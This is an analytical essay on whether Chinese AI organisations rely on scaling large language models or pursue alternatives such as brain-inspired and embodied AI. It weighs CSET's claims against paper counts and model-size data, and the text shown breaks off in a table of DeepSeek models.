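# Chinese AI research priorities: scaling and the alternatives to it

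## The claim, the organisations and what scaling means

Outside China, Chinese work on artificial intelligence (AI) is best known for its large language models. These programs learn to predict the next word by training on trillions of words of text, and can then answer questions, write software or carry out tasks. DeepSeek, Alibaba and several other Chinese firms build them, and most of the leading models are free to download. The firms are at a disadvantage because in October 2022 the US government restricted exports of the most powerful chips for training language models (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond DeepSeek*). Chinese universities and state institutes also study systems that copy features of the brain, robots that learn by acting, and methods that need little data. Many scientists in those institutes say openly that language models alone will not lead to machines with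 general intelligence.

Western analysts disagree about how much weight this second body of research deserves. They are divided over the claim that Chinese AI organisations, with state backing, are pursuing several routes to general AI, while the leading American laboratories stake their future on scaling, which means enlarging models and the computing power behind them. On this view, a route other than scaling may reach general AI first.

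The best-known statement of the claim is *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Hannas and colleagues call the usual picture of a race for data, chips, talent and energy "dangerously misleading", because it assumes that China and the United States are competing in the same arena. If they are right, counting China's chips or comparing the sizes of its models misjudges its position, and American export controls obstruct only one of its several approaches to AI. If they are wrong, the chip count is roughly the right measure and the other programmes are of minor importance.

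### What scaling is

Three quantities describe the size of a training run. Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers. Data is the text it learns from, which developers count in tokens (words or pieces of words). Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, in the run. Scaling means improving a model by raising all three together. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), most of them at OpenAI, showed in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that the three have to rise together because returns soon diminish when only the model or only the data grows.

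Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and recorded each one's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. The loss fell along a smooth curve. Researchers call such a curve a scaling law, and its general form is

$$L(C) = L_0 + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here $C$ is the training compute, $L_0$ is the loss that would remain however much compute was used, because text is never wholly predictable, $A$ is a constant, and $\alpha$ sets how fast the loss falls. Kaplan and colleagues fitted the curve without a separate floor and found $\alpha$ to be about 0.05 when the model's size suits the compute budget. At that value, doubling the compute lowers the loss by about 3 per cent, and a tenfold increase lowers it by about 11 per cent. Halving the loss would take $2^{20}$, or roughly a million, times the compute. A laboratory with money can therefore improve its models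 predictably by buying more compute, but each step takes many times as much as the one before.

Nobody has proved that the curve must continue. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) notes that a scaling law may summarise experimental results without fully explaining their causes. Lower loss is also not the same as general ability, and Chinese critics mostly focus on this difference. Tang Jie, the Tsinghua University professor who founded the model company Zhipu (now Z.ai), thinks that the scaling law "still has a long way to go". According to Hannas and colleagues, he also holds the compatible view that scaling alone does not guarantee general AI.

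A rule of thumb gives the compute of a run:

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens. The 6 comes from counting operations. As a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out afterwards how to correct each parameter costs about twice as much, which adds four.

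Google's laboratory DeepMind trained Chinchilla in 2022 with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. By the rule, this took 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.9 × 10²³ operations. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, according to the survey *EfficientLLM* (2025), which gives 5.0 × 10²³ operations. The two runs used nearly the same amount of computation, but Chinchilla was a much better model. From this and more than 400 other runs, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that whenever a model's size doubles, its training data should double too. Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most of any extra computation into size.

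The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts the Chinchilla rule at about 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting $20N$ for $D$ makes the compute $120N^2$, so a model ten times larger needs a hundred times the compute. Developers often train on far more tokens than this to get a small model that is cheap to run. A model with few parameters may therefore have had a large training run, which is one reason to distrust comparisons based on parameter count alone.

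This arithmetic covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text. Developers now also use large amounts of compute for reinforcement learning and for running the finished model. In reinforcement learning, the pretrained model attempts tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics or coding problems, and the training strengthens whatever led to a right answer. Good tasks with reliable checks are then as scarce as text, and $6ND$ undercounts the compute, because the model has to generate its attempts before it can learn from them. When the finished model is used, it can write out a long chain of reasoning, or several, from which a checking step picks the best. This takes more compute per answer and leaves the parameters unchanged. A laboratory could keep its pretraining runs the same size and still multiply its compute in the other two stages, so a Chinese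 firm that has stopped enlarging its models has not necessarily turned away from the large-model method.

### Efficiency work, additions and replacements

Research can relate to scaling in three ways. Efficiency work gets the same result from less compute and keeps the large-model method. An addition joins something new to a large pretrained model, such as a robot body or a world model, which predicts the next state of an environment. A replacement aims to reach general AI without a large pretrained model at its core.

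DeepSeek's V3.2 is an example of work to make large language models more efficient. An ordinary language model relates each token to every earlier one, so the computation it needs climbs steeply as the text gets longer. V3.2 uses sparse attention, which relates each token to only some of the others. According to the 2026 Brookings commentary *China is running multiple AI races*, the model nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 on complex reasoning, probably with far less compute. Some of this may be due to distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. American laboratories accuse DeepSeek of this practice.

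Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Z.ai, has described a way to build on a large pretrained model, in an interview that Qian quotes in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. In his account, developers first build a "brain" that handles language and images. They then give it hands and feet so that it can act on the world, and it learns again from the results. The later steps all depend on the pretrained model.

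Zeng Yi, who directs a brain-inspired AI laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation (CASIA), is pursuing a replacement for scaling. He is building a general AI platform from spiking neural networks, whose units signal only at discrete moments, as nerve cells do. Hannas and colleagues quote his view that only a system that mirrors the brain's structure and the workings of evolution will be truly meaningful and beneficial to people.

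These cases differ greatly in how much they support the claim. A firm whose attention method needs less compute gets more out of every chip and can use the freed compute for a larger run, so its chips matter as much as before. With an addition, chips still determine the quality of the central model, but robots and data from physical trials also begin to matter. Only a replacement that worked would make the number of chips irrelevant, so the strong form of the claim depends on replacements.

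Whether a project counts as efficiency work or as a replacement for large models depends on what it does, not on its subject. Xu Bo, CASIA's director, and the neuroscientist Pu Muming have suggested that learning rules closer to biology might improve on or even replace backpropagation, the standard but computationally intensive procedure for correcting a model's parameters. Such a rule would be efficiency work if it trained the same large model with less computation, and a replacement if it made the large model unnecessary. Work on robots divides in the same way, depending on what kind of system controls the robot.

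### Who does the research and who pays

Platform companies are the big technology firms with model teams of their own, chiefly Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, with Baidu and Huawei beside them. They pay for research out of their other businesses, and they want models to run in their cloud services, phones and consumer apps. The sums are large by Chinese standards. In early 2025 Alibaba committed 380 billion yuan, about $52 billion, to cloud and AI hardware over three years, which ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate from that year between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic", puts above the company's whole capital spending from 2015 to 2024. Products are not the only stated aim. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has given a 25-minute speech on how the company means to reach human-level AI and then go beyond it, as Chan (2026) reports in *Does China care about AGI?*

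The start-up labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and MiniMax, are younger firms whose main business is building AI models. Their founders talk about human-level AI more freely than almost anyone else in China, and DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng has called it his company's destination. ChinaTalk reported in early 2025 that the investment fund High-Flyer was paying for all of DeepSeek, which had no outside investors, that Moonshot had about $1 billion from Alibaba, and that Zhipu (now Z.ai) had $341 million from Alibaba and Tencent. Several state-led funds also invested in Zhipu in March of that year. The platform companies therefore own parts of some of the start-ups that compete with them. MiniMax listed its shares in Hong Kong around the turn of 2026.

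The remaining organisations are state-backed institutes, mainly the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), CASIA and Shanghai AI Laboratory. National and city governments support them, and Beijing's support is on a large scale. Heide, in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* (2023), reports that the municipal government works with national bodies to back its institutes and was then arranging subsidised computing for the city's model developers. The institutes do basic research, and some pursue routes that a firm with products to ship has little reason to fund. Zhu Songchun founded BIGAI on the premise that training language models on ever more data is a dead end. BAAI has wider interests, including a large commitment to brain emulation, and now expects world models to become the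 main route to human-level AI.

The institutes' leaders also hold university posts. Zhu is a dean at Peking University, and Xu Bo is a dean at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences. Tang Jie has been a Tsinghua professor, a leading figure at BAAI and the founder of a start-up lab at the same time.

Scientists' scepticism is good evidence that scaling is debated in China, but weaker evidence of what the country spends money on. Most of the Chinese scientists whom Hannas and colleagues quote against language models work at institutes and universities, while the platform companies have the most money. Three years earlier, much the same CSET team wrote in *China's Advanced AI Research* (2022) that compute-intensive "big data" approaches were the main focus of resources and attention, in China as elsewhere. That was before ChatGPT, which must have drawn more money to these approaches.

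### What 通用人工智能 means

The Chinese name for the goal is 通用人工智能 (*tōngyòng réngōng zhìnéng*). The last four characters mean "artificial intelligence", and the first two mean "general" or "for general use". Translators render the phrase as artificial general intelligence (AGI), general AI or general-purpose AI, and Heide notes that the choice depends on context. AGI usually means a system that matches people across nearly all mental work, while general-purpose AI may mean only a system that handles many kinds of task, as chatbots already do. The translation therefore affects whether a government's promise to develop the technology reads as momentous or as ordinary technology policy.

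Hannas and Chang think the dispute has no substance because both terms mean the same thing. In an interview with Mercy Kuo for *The Diplomat*, they say that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel popularised "AGI" in the early 2000s and that his colleague Pei Wang proposed its Chinese equivalent. Their team has read thousands of Chinese AI documents and finds the two terms used interchangeably, often with "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese.

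Chan reads the official texts differently. The State Council's 2017 AI plan contains the phrase once, in passing, in a line about mathematical models and theories. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, used it in April 2023, and a later *People's Daily* article contrasted it with "specialised" AI, which can do only set tasks. Chan takes the phrase here to mean general-purpose AI. In the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (2025), Matthew Johnson instead counts the 2017 wording as evidence that the party had AGI in mind from the start.

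Chan is more convincing about 2017, because a single phrase in a list of research topics is weak evidence. The 2023 article supports him less than it seems to. In his own translation, it equates general AI with "strong AI" and describes a system that generalises and draws inferences as a person does, which is well beyond a chatbot with many uses. CSET's usage has also been inconsistent. In 2022, Hannas and colleagues took the Chinese phrase to mean a search for more broadly capable AI that might fall short of, equal or exceed human ability, and they rejected "AGI" as a label. When CSET translated a 2025 interview with Zhu Songchun, who clearly wants human-like intelligence, it used the title *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*.

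Writers who intend the strong sense can show it by switching to the Latin letters "AGI". Liang Wenfeng did so when he named DeepSeek's goal. *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, a January 2025 essay in the army's newspaper by two professors at China's National Defense University, spells out the Chinese term once and uses "AGI" from then on. Its English translator takes this as a deliberate signal. This clue is rare in official plans. Qian accepts the weak reading for 2017 but thinks it can no longer be assumed for the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, where the phrase appears separately from "general-purpose large models".

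The literal translation, "general AI", suits the Chinese phrase because it leaves open which meaning a speaker intends. This ambiguity matters most to the claim about research routes when officials call for new paths to general AI. If they mean human-level intelligence, state support for robots and brain-inspired systems looks like a hedge in case scaling fails. If they mean AI that is useful in many settings, the same support may be industrial policy for factories and an ageing workforce.

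## The case that China spreads its research across many paths

Nobody knows yet what kind of research will produce general AI, and Hannas and colleagues build their case on that uncertainty. If large language models turn out to be a dead end, countries that put nearly all their money and talent into them will have to start again, while a country that kept up other lines of research can switch. Hannas and colleagues think that the United States and Europe have concentrated almost entirely on large language models, and that China has deliberately kept up other lines of research.

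### Monoculture, portfolio and solar panels

Hannas and colleagues call the Western position a "monoculture", a farming term for growing a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. Investment did much to create it. Venture capitalists put more than $36 billion into generative AI in 2023, more than double the previous year's total, and companies with that much at stake find it hard to imagine another method. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, complained in 2024 that language models had "sucked the oxygen out of the room". Hannas and colleagues add that commercial interests have already made it harder for American academics to work on anything else.

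Spreading research across many paths would matter little if language models were sure to succeed, so Hannas and colleagues also argue that these models have technical flaws. They say nothing in a language model's design explicitly reasons or separates stored facts from plausible guesses. They see no theoretical basis for scaling supporters' expectation that reasoning will emerge as prediction improves. They also cite a 2024 *Nature* paper by Lexin Zhou and colleagues as evidence that larger models are more likely to give wrong answers. They compare repairing these faults to playing whack-a-mole, because the faults are hidden among billions of parameters.

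Hannas and colleagues argue that China has prepared for the possibility that the faults of language models are permanent. They accept that China builds these models on a huge scale, but argue that it differs from the West because its leading scientists and officials recognise the models' limits and the state also supports other work, above all on brain-inspired systems and on robots that learn by acting. Wu Zhaohui, a senior science official, said in March 2024 that China must explore general AI by several routes. State institutes do not have to show a quick profit, and Hannas and colleagues think this could make directed research more effective than Western research, other things being equal.

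Hannas and colleagues cite solar power as a precedent. At the start of the century, the Chinese government decided to lead the world in solar panels. Its policies and investment made the panels more efficient and brought economies of scale, and China now makes at least 75 per cent of the world's supply. They suggest that strategic investment in other routes to general AI could repeat this success in a more important field.

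They also think the Chinese state has a political motive. Nobody can fully inspect how a large model reaches its answers, so censors cannot be sure what it will say. Zhu Songchun, the director of BIGAI, wants an AI that sets its own tasks but is motivated by values its designers build in. The Tong Test, his proposed examination for general AI, scores a system's values along with its vision, language and learning. Leaders who fear that chatbots will undermine the Party might well prefer such a system. The motive is plausible, but the state has not held back large models to wait for AI that is easier to control. In July 2023 the internet regulator and other agencies issued rules that allowed companies to offer generative AI services to the public.

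The solar comparison is weaker than it looks because solar panels already worked when China set out to dominate the industry, and the task was to make them better and cheaper. Brain-inspired general AI does not yet exist in any form that mass production could improve. Large language models are a closer match for the solar panels of 2000, because they work and engineers keep finding ways to cut their cost. A government that wanted to repeat its solar strategy would probably start with them or with robots.

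A bigger problem is that Hannas and colleagues write that China directs "significant resources" at other routes but give no sum. If nearly all the money goes to one route, China could fund ten others and still lose most of its investment if that route fails.

The United States has also funded some alternatives to scaling. Zhu, the Chinese scientist who features most heavily in the case that China spreads its research across many paths, was a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), before he moved to China in 2020. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) points out that several grants from the defence research agency DARPA and other parts of the Defense Department supported his work at UCLA.

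### What the scientists propose

Hannas and colleagues quote several senior scientists to show that doubts about language models reach the top of Chinese AI research. The doubts are genuine, but while some of the scientists think a large pretrained model is the wrong starting point, others want to build on one.

Zhu, the most direct of the first group, says that adding parameters to existing large models cannot achieve general AI. He compares the progress of China's language models to climbing Everest when the real goal is the moon. He objects that such models cannot be interpreted, may leak data, lack a cognitive architecture, and cannot reason about causes or mathematics. He wants "small data, big task", a system that learns from little data how to handle a great many tasks, whereas language models are trained on enormous amounts of data for one simple task, predicting the next word.

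Zeng Yi, the CASIA researcher who is building a general AI platform from spiking neural networks, also belongs in this group. Hannas and colleagues quote a statement he made in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it expresses a long-standing commitment to copying the brain and cannot be a judgment of the models that followed. They also cite Shen Xiangyang and Li Wu. Shen, a former executive vice-president of Microsoft, agrees with the view, which he attributes to the American critic Gary Marcus, that ChatGPT's technical route will not lead to real intelligence however far it develops. Li, who directs a neuroscience laboratory at Beijing Normal University, objects more narrowly to developers who care only about raising the number of parameters.

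Tang Jie wants to add to large models rather than replace them, and he expects the scaling law to hold a good deal further. He thinks that human-level AI requires models to be "embodied in the world". He also thinks that studying the brain may offer useful ideas, though he does not believe a machine has to work the way the brain does. By May 2024 Zhipu, the company he founded to build large models, had 800 staff and a valuation of $2.5 billion.

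Huang Tiejun, BAAI's founder, takes a position between the two groups. He lists three paths to general AI: large models that learn from big data, embodied models that learn through reinforcement, and emulation of the brain. The third could in principle do without a large language model. Huang expects scaling laws to keep working, but he objects that language models learn from a fixed store of data, while an intelligent system must take in input from several senses at once and in real time. He thinks general AI will come from integrating the three paths.

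Xu Bo and Pu Muming have ideas about replacing backpropagation, which would change how models learn, but they also expect embodiment to help language models develop towards general AI. They point out that artificial networks grow by adding neurons, layers and connections, and lack the brain's many types of cell, selective wiring and separate modules. In a February 2025 interview, Pu went further and said that a language model "can serve as the brain of the robot", a clear example of adding to a large model rather than replacing it.

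Zhang Yaqin, a former president of Baidu who now heads an AI institute at Tsinghua, says language models waste computation, do not truly understand the physical world, and have trouble with what he calls "boundaries". He proposes combining large models with physical principles and knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts and the links between them.

The argument rests chiefly on six scientists: Zhu, Zeng, Tang, Huang, Xu and Zhang. Only Zhu and Zeng clearly want to do without a large pretrained model. The other four think scaling is insufficient, which is a weaker claim that many people who work on scaling would accept.

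The CSET paper *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, December 2025) blurs this difference. It names Zhu, Zeng, Tang and Huang as Chinese examples of specialists who believe that no number of enhancements to statistical models will achieve human-level intelligence. The description fits Zhu and Zeng, but Tang and Huang propose enhancements to these models.

The complaints are also largely shared outside China. Hannas and colleagues say that Chinese and foreign experts make similar ones because they face the same problems and talk to each other. Their list of Western sceptics includes Yann LeCun, who was chief AI scientist at Meta when he said that language models would not reach human intelligence. If senior scientists in both countries doubt language models, their doubts cannot explain why the two countries would spend differently. Hannas and colleagues also do not say how they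 chose whom to quote, and they include no Chinese supporters of scaling for comparison.

### The search for papers

Researchers' papers are better evidence than their remarks to journalists, because a paper takes months of work. Hannas and colleagues therefore looked for papers that would show whether the faults of language models were driving Chinese scholars towards other approaches.

They first searched CSET's own collection, which merges Web of Science, OpenAlex and four other databases, for papers from 2021 or later with mainly Chinese authors. Each paper had to match both a term for language models, such as "LLM", "GPT" or "LLaMA", and a term for general AI, such as 通用人工智能, "AGI" or "strong AI". This search produced about 35 papers. A separate web search, chiefly of Chinese institutes' sites, produced 43 more.

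The lead analyst then rejected 15 of these 78 papers as off topic. The team's subject expert reviewed the remaining 63 and chose 24 as examples of Chinese research on the problems that keep large models from becoming general AI. Hannas and colleagues list all 24 titles and conclude that "major elements" of the Chinese AI community question whether language models can reach general AI and are considering or pursuing other ways to reach it.

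Sorted by title according to their relation to scaling, the 24 papers divide as follows.

| What the paper does | Papers | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Improves a large model or makes computing cheaper | 5 | Prompt learning; parameter-efficient fine-tuning; adapting models to specialist fields; controlling a model's output; a chip that computes with light |
| Adds to a pretrained model or gives an AI a body | 2 | Extending an image-and-text model to video; an agent that acts in a three-dimensional world |
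| Develops something that might replace a large model | 5 | Spiking networks (two papers); a brain-inspired learning rule; learning from a few examples; learning through communication |
| Tests, surveys, criticises or applies AI without offering a different system | 12 | Tests of logic and long texts; surveys of hallucination and of learning from prompts; the Tong Test |

Half of the papers on the list propose no new route. Some of these criticize language models, including one that Zhu co-wrote on the "missing pieces" that keep such models from general intelligence. Others do not, and in one of them Cheng Bing welcomes ChatGPT and similar models for the new possibilities they offer economists and social scientists.

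The first row contains work that would be useful to any laboratory committed to scaling. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning adapts a trained model to a new task by adjusting only a small part of its parameters, which avoids most of the computation needed to train it again. Prompt learning improves how well a model performs a task after seeing a few examples. One of the five papers, on controlling a pretrained model's output, lists Tang Jie and Yang Zhilin as authors. Yang later founded Moonshot AI, a start-up that builds large models.

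Only the five papers in the third row directly support the strong form of the claim, and all five come from a very small circle. Zhu is an author of two, Zeng of two and Xu Bo of one. Hannas and colleagues say that the presence of Tang, Zhang, Xu, Zhu and Zeng on many of the papers adds authenticity to their public statements. That is true for Zhu and Zeng, but Zhang's only paper on the list is a survey of personal assistants built on language models, and Tang's only paper is the one he wrote with Yang.

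The papers' origins are just as concentrated, with Beijing institutions accounting for 57 of the 75 Chinese affiliations the team counted (76 per cent). Peking University appears most often, 18 times, and BIGAI appears ten times. The count fairly reflects where researchers discuss general AI in academic papers, but it leaves out much of what companies do, since firms in Hangzhou and Shenzhen have less reason to publish essays on the subject.

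### Weaknesses of the method

The search terms largely decided the outcome. A paper had to mention both language models and general AI, and researchers who mention both are often asking whether one leads to the other. Engineers who train a bigger model, or find a cheaper way to train it, need not use the words "general AI". The terms can also miss papers that would support Hannas and colleagues' case, because a researcher who builds spiking networks may have no reason to mention language models. The count of 35 is therefore a poor measure of the amount of either kind of work. The expert then narrowed the set further by keeping the papers that fitted the question, and Hannas and colleagues do not describe the content of the other 39.

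They also give no total for Chinese work on advanced AI, so a reader cannot tell whether the 24 papers are a third of it or a tiny fraction. They did not run the same search on American authors either. If they had, they would surely have found papers on hallucination, weak reasoning and the need for robots to have bodies, because their own opening chapter cites many by Western authors.

Within these limits, the study shows that well-known researchers at the best Chinese institutions were working on alternatives and publishing the results in good journals, including *Science Advances* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Chinese researchers were therefore not only copying American language models. But a claim about how China divides its research effort needs proportions, which the 24 papers cannot provide.

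### Counts by country

Larger counts are available, but they measure something slightly different. In *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2025) started with 168,331 papers from 77 leading computer science conferences between 2019 and 2024. They used a small language model to identify the papers about language models from their titles and abstracts. The number of these papers rose from 503 in 2019 to 7,109 in 2024. The researchers then used software to group the papers into 50 topics and assign each paper to the countries of its authors' institutions.

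The United States came first and China second in every year. (Hong Kong, which Xia and colleagues count separately, had risen to fourth by 2024.) The United States, China and Britain, the three leading countries, shared their main priorities of adapting language models efficiently, improving their reasoning and reducing hallucination. Hannas and colleagues take Chinese work on much the same problems as a sign of disillusion with language models. But if American and British researchers work on them just as keenly, a Chinese paper on hallucination is not evidence of lost faith in language models, since the researchers may simply want to improve them.

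Xia and colleagues did find that American papers leaned towards applications and prompting, and Chinese papers towards vision-language models, which take in images as well as text. Vision-language models are the most distinctive Chinese interest in the data, but they add to large models, so they don't support the case for separate paths, even by CSET's own standard. In a note to their January report, Hannas and colleagues say that pictures, sound and video do not fundamentally increase a language model's intelligence, and that their criticisms apply to models with these inputs too. When Xia and colleagues speculate about the reasons for the national differences, they associate robotics with the United States and systems that combine several kinds of input with China. This is the opposite of what one would expect if the Chinese were the ones putting language models into robots.

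Xia and colleagues counted only papers about language models, so their figures show how Chinese researchers divide their attention within that field but not how many work outside it. A small model also did the first sorting and will have made mistakes. Even so, their study is much larger than that of Hannas and colleagues, who base their claim about China's research on 24 papers from more than three years. The conferences Xia and colleagues covered accepted over 7,000 papers on language models in 2024 alone.

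Researchers at Zhejiang University and their colleagues grouped more than 100,000 papers from 22 conferences, published between 2020 and 2025, into over 300 topics (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval*). Work on safety and robustness grew fastest. Research on language models also grew rapidly, and by 2025 there were more than 200 papers a year on each of reasoning, long texts and training models to follow human preferences. The study doesn't break down topics by country, but it does compare institutions. Tsinghua published the most papers, and its specialities included knowledge distillation, a kind of efficiency research. Robotic grasping was a speciality of Carnegie Mellon University. These are only two universities, and the sample leaves out Chinese-language journals, where some brain-inspired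 work may appear.

In December 2025, Hannas and colleagues at CSET published their own count of embodied AI papers from Chinese institutions. They searched their merged collection and a large Chinese database for papers from January 2022 to September 2025. The number began rising in mid-2023 and jumped in the second quarter of 2025. Tsinghua had the most papers, with 43, and Peking University had 26. The top twelve institutions had 199 in total, or somewhat fewer if they wrote some of the papers together. The only company in the top 25 was China Unicom, a state-owned telephone operator.

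The growth is clear, but it may reflect growth worldwide. Hannas and colleagues counted only papers from Chinese institutions, so their figures can't show whether China does more of this work than the United States or is moving into it faster. None of these studies compares countries on spiking networks. The claim that China puts unusual weight on brain-inspired and embodied research therefore remains untested.

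### Reasoning models

The technical half of the argument has aged badly in its judgment of reasoning models. Hannas and colleagues wrote as the first of these models were appearing. They knew of OpenAI's o1 and thought its better results probably came from chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. They believed this and similar techniques helped but did not supply the missing "reasoning engine".

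One measure that Hannas and colleagues cite was already out of date when their report appeared in January 2025. In a note, they refer to the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from one or two examples. People solved 80 per cent on average and the best AI systems about 30 per cent. Hannas and colleagues took this as a sign that the models matched patterns and could not handle new problems. But in December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, announced that OpenAI's o3, the successor to o1, had scored 75.7 per cent, or 87.5 per cent with far more computation. OpenAI is one of the firms the report criticises for continuing with the same approach. The two sets of results may not come from identical conditions, but that could hardly account for such a difference.

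Chinese laboratories have taken the same approach. Brookings describes how Moonshot built a reasoning model close to the frontier by applying quantisation during training, which stores each number in fewer bits so that the model needs less memory and runs faster. Like DeepSeek's V3.2, Moonshot's model is a large language model without the kind of separate reasoning engine that Hannas and colleagues thought necessary.

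They could reply, correctly, that a high score does not prove that the model reasons as a person does. But their argument was that language models could not improve without the missing engine, and the models improved without it. The objection about hallucination is stronger. A model can solve hard puzzles and still confidently state a falsehood, so the scores do not show whether it can tell what it knows from what it has made up.

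The way reasoning models learn also makes the contrast between American and Chinese research harder to draw. Hannas and colleagues cite deep reinforcement learning as a past success of brain-inspired AI. It combines neural networks with a method modelled on how the brain learns from rewards, and it was the basis of AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat human champions at Go. Today's reasoning models come from much the same combination, with a large language model as the neural network. If deep reinforcement learning counts as a brain-inspired path, American companies have followed it with great success by adding it to scaling.

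### The replies since 2025

The CSET team has had two large events to respond to, DeepSeek's sudden fame in January 2025 and the Chinese enthusiasm for robots that followed. Its May 2025 report covers Wuhan, the inland city where CASIA and a Peking University group are testing AI in industry and public administration. In it, Hannas and colleagues treat DeepSeek as confirmation of their view, writing that scaled-up models "may not be the only or even most viable path forward". They argue that because DeepSeek needed less computation, Chinese organisations may have other routes to general AI, "such as better algorithms or typologically different solutions".

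In that phrase, a better algorithm for a large language model is efficiency work, while a different type of solution could be a replacement. DeepSeek is evidence only for the first. The same report concedes, more directly than the January one, that large models "continue to account for a significant part" of China's AI investment. In comments to *Newsweek* about the Wuhan report, which CSET reproduces, Hannas argued that spending billions more on data centres "isn't enough" and that the United States needs competing approaches. This is sensible advice for a country that already has the data centres, and it would be even if China's own research portfolio were small.

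By December 2025 the team's argument had shifted again. Embodiment was now perhaps the next big phase of AI development in China, and the team quoted many scientists who said so. Tan Tieniu, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, called embodiment the only way for AI to develop sustainably. The robotics researchers Lu Cewu and Wang He wrote that large models' lack of physical interaction had become a bottleneck on the path to AGI. But several of the scientists quoted see robots as the next stage of language models. Yao Qizhi (Andrew Yao), a Turing Award winner whose institute hosted one of the first forums on the subject, called embodied AGI "the next step of large language models". That places him with Tang and Pu, among those who want to add to large models.

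Hannas and colleagues are also more cautious about results than before. They still say that language models show "limited reasoning ability", though the source they give is their own January report. But they acknowledge that researchers have trouble transferring what robots learn in simulation to the real world, and that embodiment by itself "will not lead automatically to AGI" and may only produce more useful robots.

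Other analysts suspect that Chinese officials only want more useful robots. Chan (2026) told a House of Representatives committee in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that Chinese policymakers want a powerful general-purpose technology rather than AGI. MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, lists growth, economic and military power, and "possibly" AGI among the benefits that officials see in embodied AI. If these analysts are right, the state is not funding robots as a hedge against the failure of language models.

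Hannas and Chang answer, in their interview with Kuo, that China and the United States are "talking the same endgame". In December their team added that Chinese scientists and officials see no contradiction between useful applications and the pursuit of AGI. A government can want both, but in that case an outsider can learn little from its motives about which research it would protect if it had to choose.

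Companies can mean something different by several paths. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has said that his laboratory is betting on three routes to AGI. Qian lists them as mathematics and code, natural language, and multimodality, meaning models that handle images and other inputs as well as text. DeepSeek pursues all three with large pretrained models.

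## The case that leading Chinese labs scale as far as their chips allow

Like DeepSeek, the other firms behind China's best systems rely on large pretrained models. Some analysts conclude that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai use the same method as OpenAI and Anthropic, and would take it just as far if they could get the chips. These analysts think any good lab with a fraction of the hardware would also do smaller training runs and find clever ways to save computation.

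The case starts from the premise that compute matters more than anything else in deciding which companies can compete at the frontier. This premise comes from *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI. Qian's autumn 2026 essay on American fears of losing a race with China calls advanced chips and memory the binding constraint on Chinese computing power.

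The argument applies only to the firms near the frontier. A shortage of American chips cannot explain Zhu Songchun's institute or Zeng Yi's spiking networks, because Zhu moved to China in 2020, two years before the export controls, and Zeng committed to copying the brain even earlier. Hannas and colleagues could therefore be right about the institutes while Epoch AI is right about the firms. They would then disagree only about which group leads China's effort to build general AI.

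### Scaling in China before the controls

Three years before Kaplan and colleagues published their curves, Joel Hestness and colleagues at the search company Baidu trained networks for translation, language modelling, and image and speech recognition on increasing amounts of data. *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) reports that the error fell along a smooth power law in each case. The team worked at Baidu's Silicon Valley laboratory, so the study is weak evidence of what researchers in Beijing then believed.

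In 2019, Tang Jie's group at Tsinghua, in Beijing, paused its work on graph neural networks, which learn from webs of linked items, and on knowledge graphs. The group had a strong international reputation in both fields, but it moved everyone to large models, as Tang recalls in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), a translated record of a Beijing conference. Z.ai grew out of that decision. This is only one group, but it narrowed its research to large models three years before Washington restricted any chips.

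In June 2021 BAAI announced WuDao 2.0, a project that Tang led. The model had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. It was a mixture of experts, a model split into many parts of which only a few run for each token, so training it took far less compute than training an ordinary model of that size would have. Still, BAAI, a state-backed institute that now expects world models to become the main route, was trying in 2021 to build the largest model in the world.

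### The size of the models

Nearly all the leading Chinese models are now mixtures of experts, so each has both a total parameter count and an active count, which includes only the parameters that run for any one token. In the rule of thumb $C \approx 6ND$, $N$ has to be the active count, because idle parameters require no computation. The last column below applies the rule to each model.

| Model | Year | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Pretraining compute by the rule (10²⁴ FLOP) |
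|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 2024 | 236 | 21 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 | 37 | 14.8 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1,600 | 49 | 33 | 9.7 |
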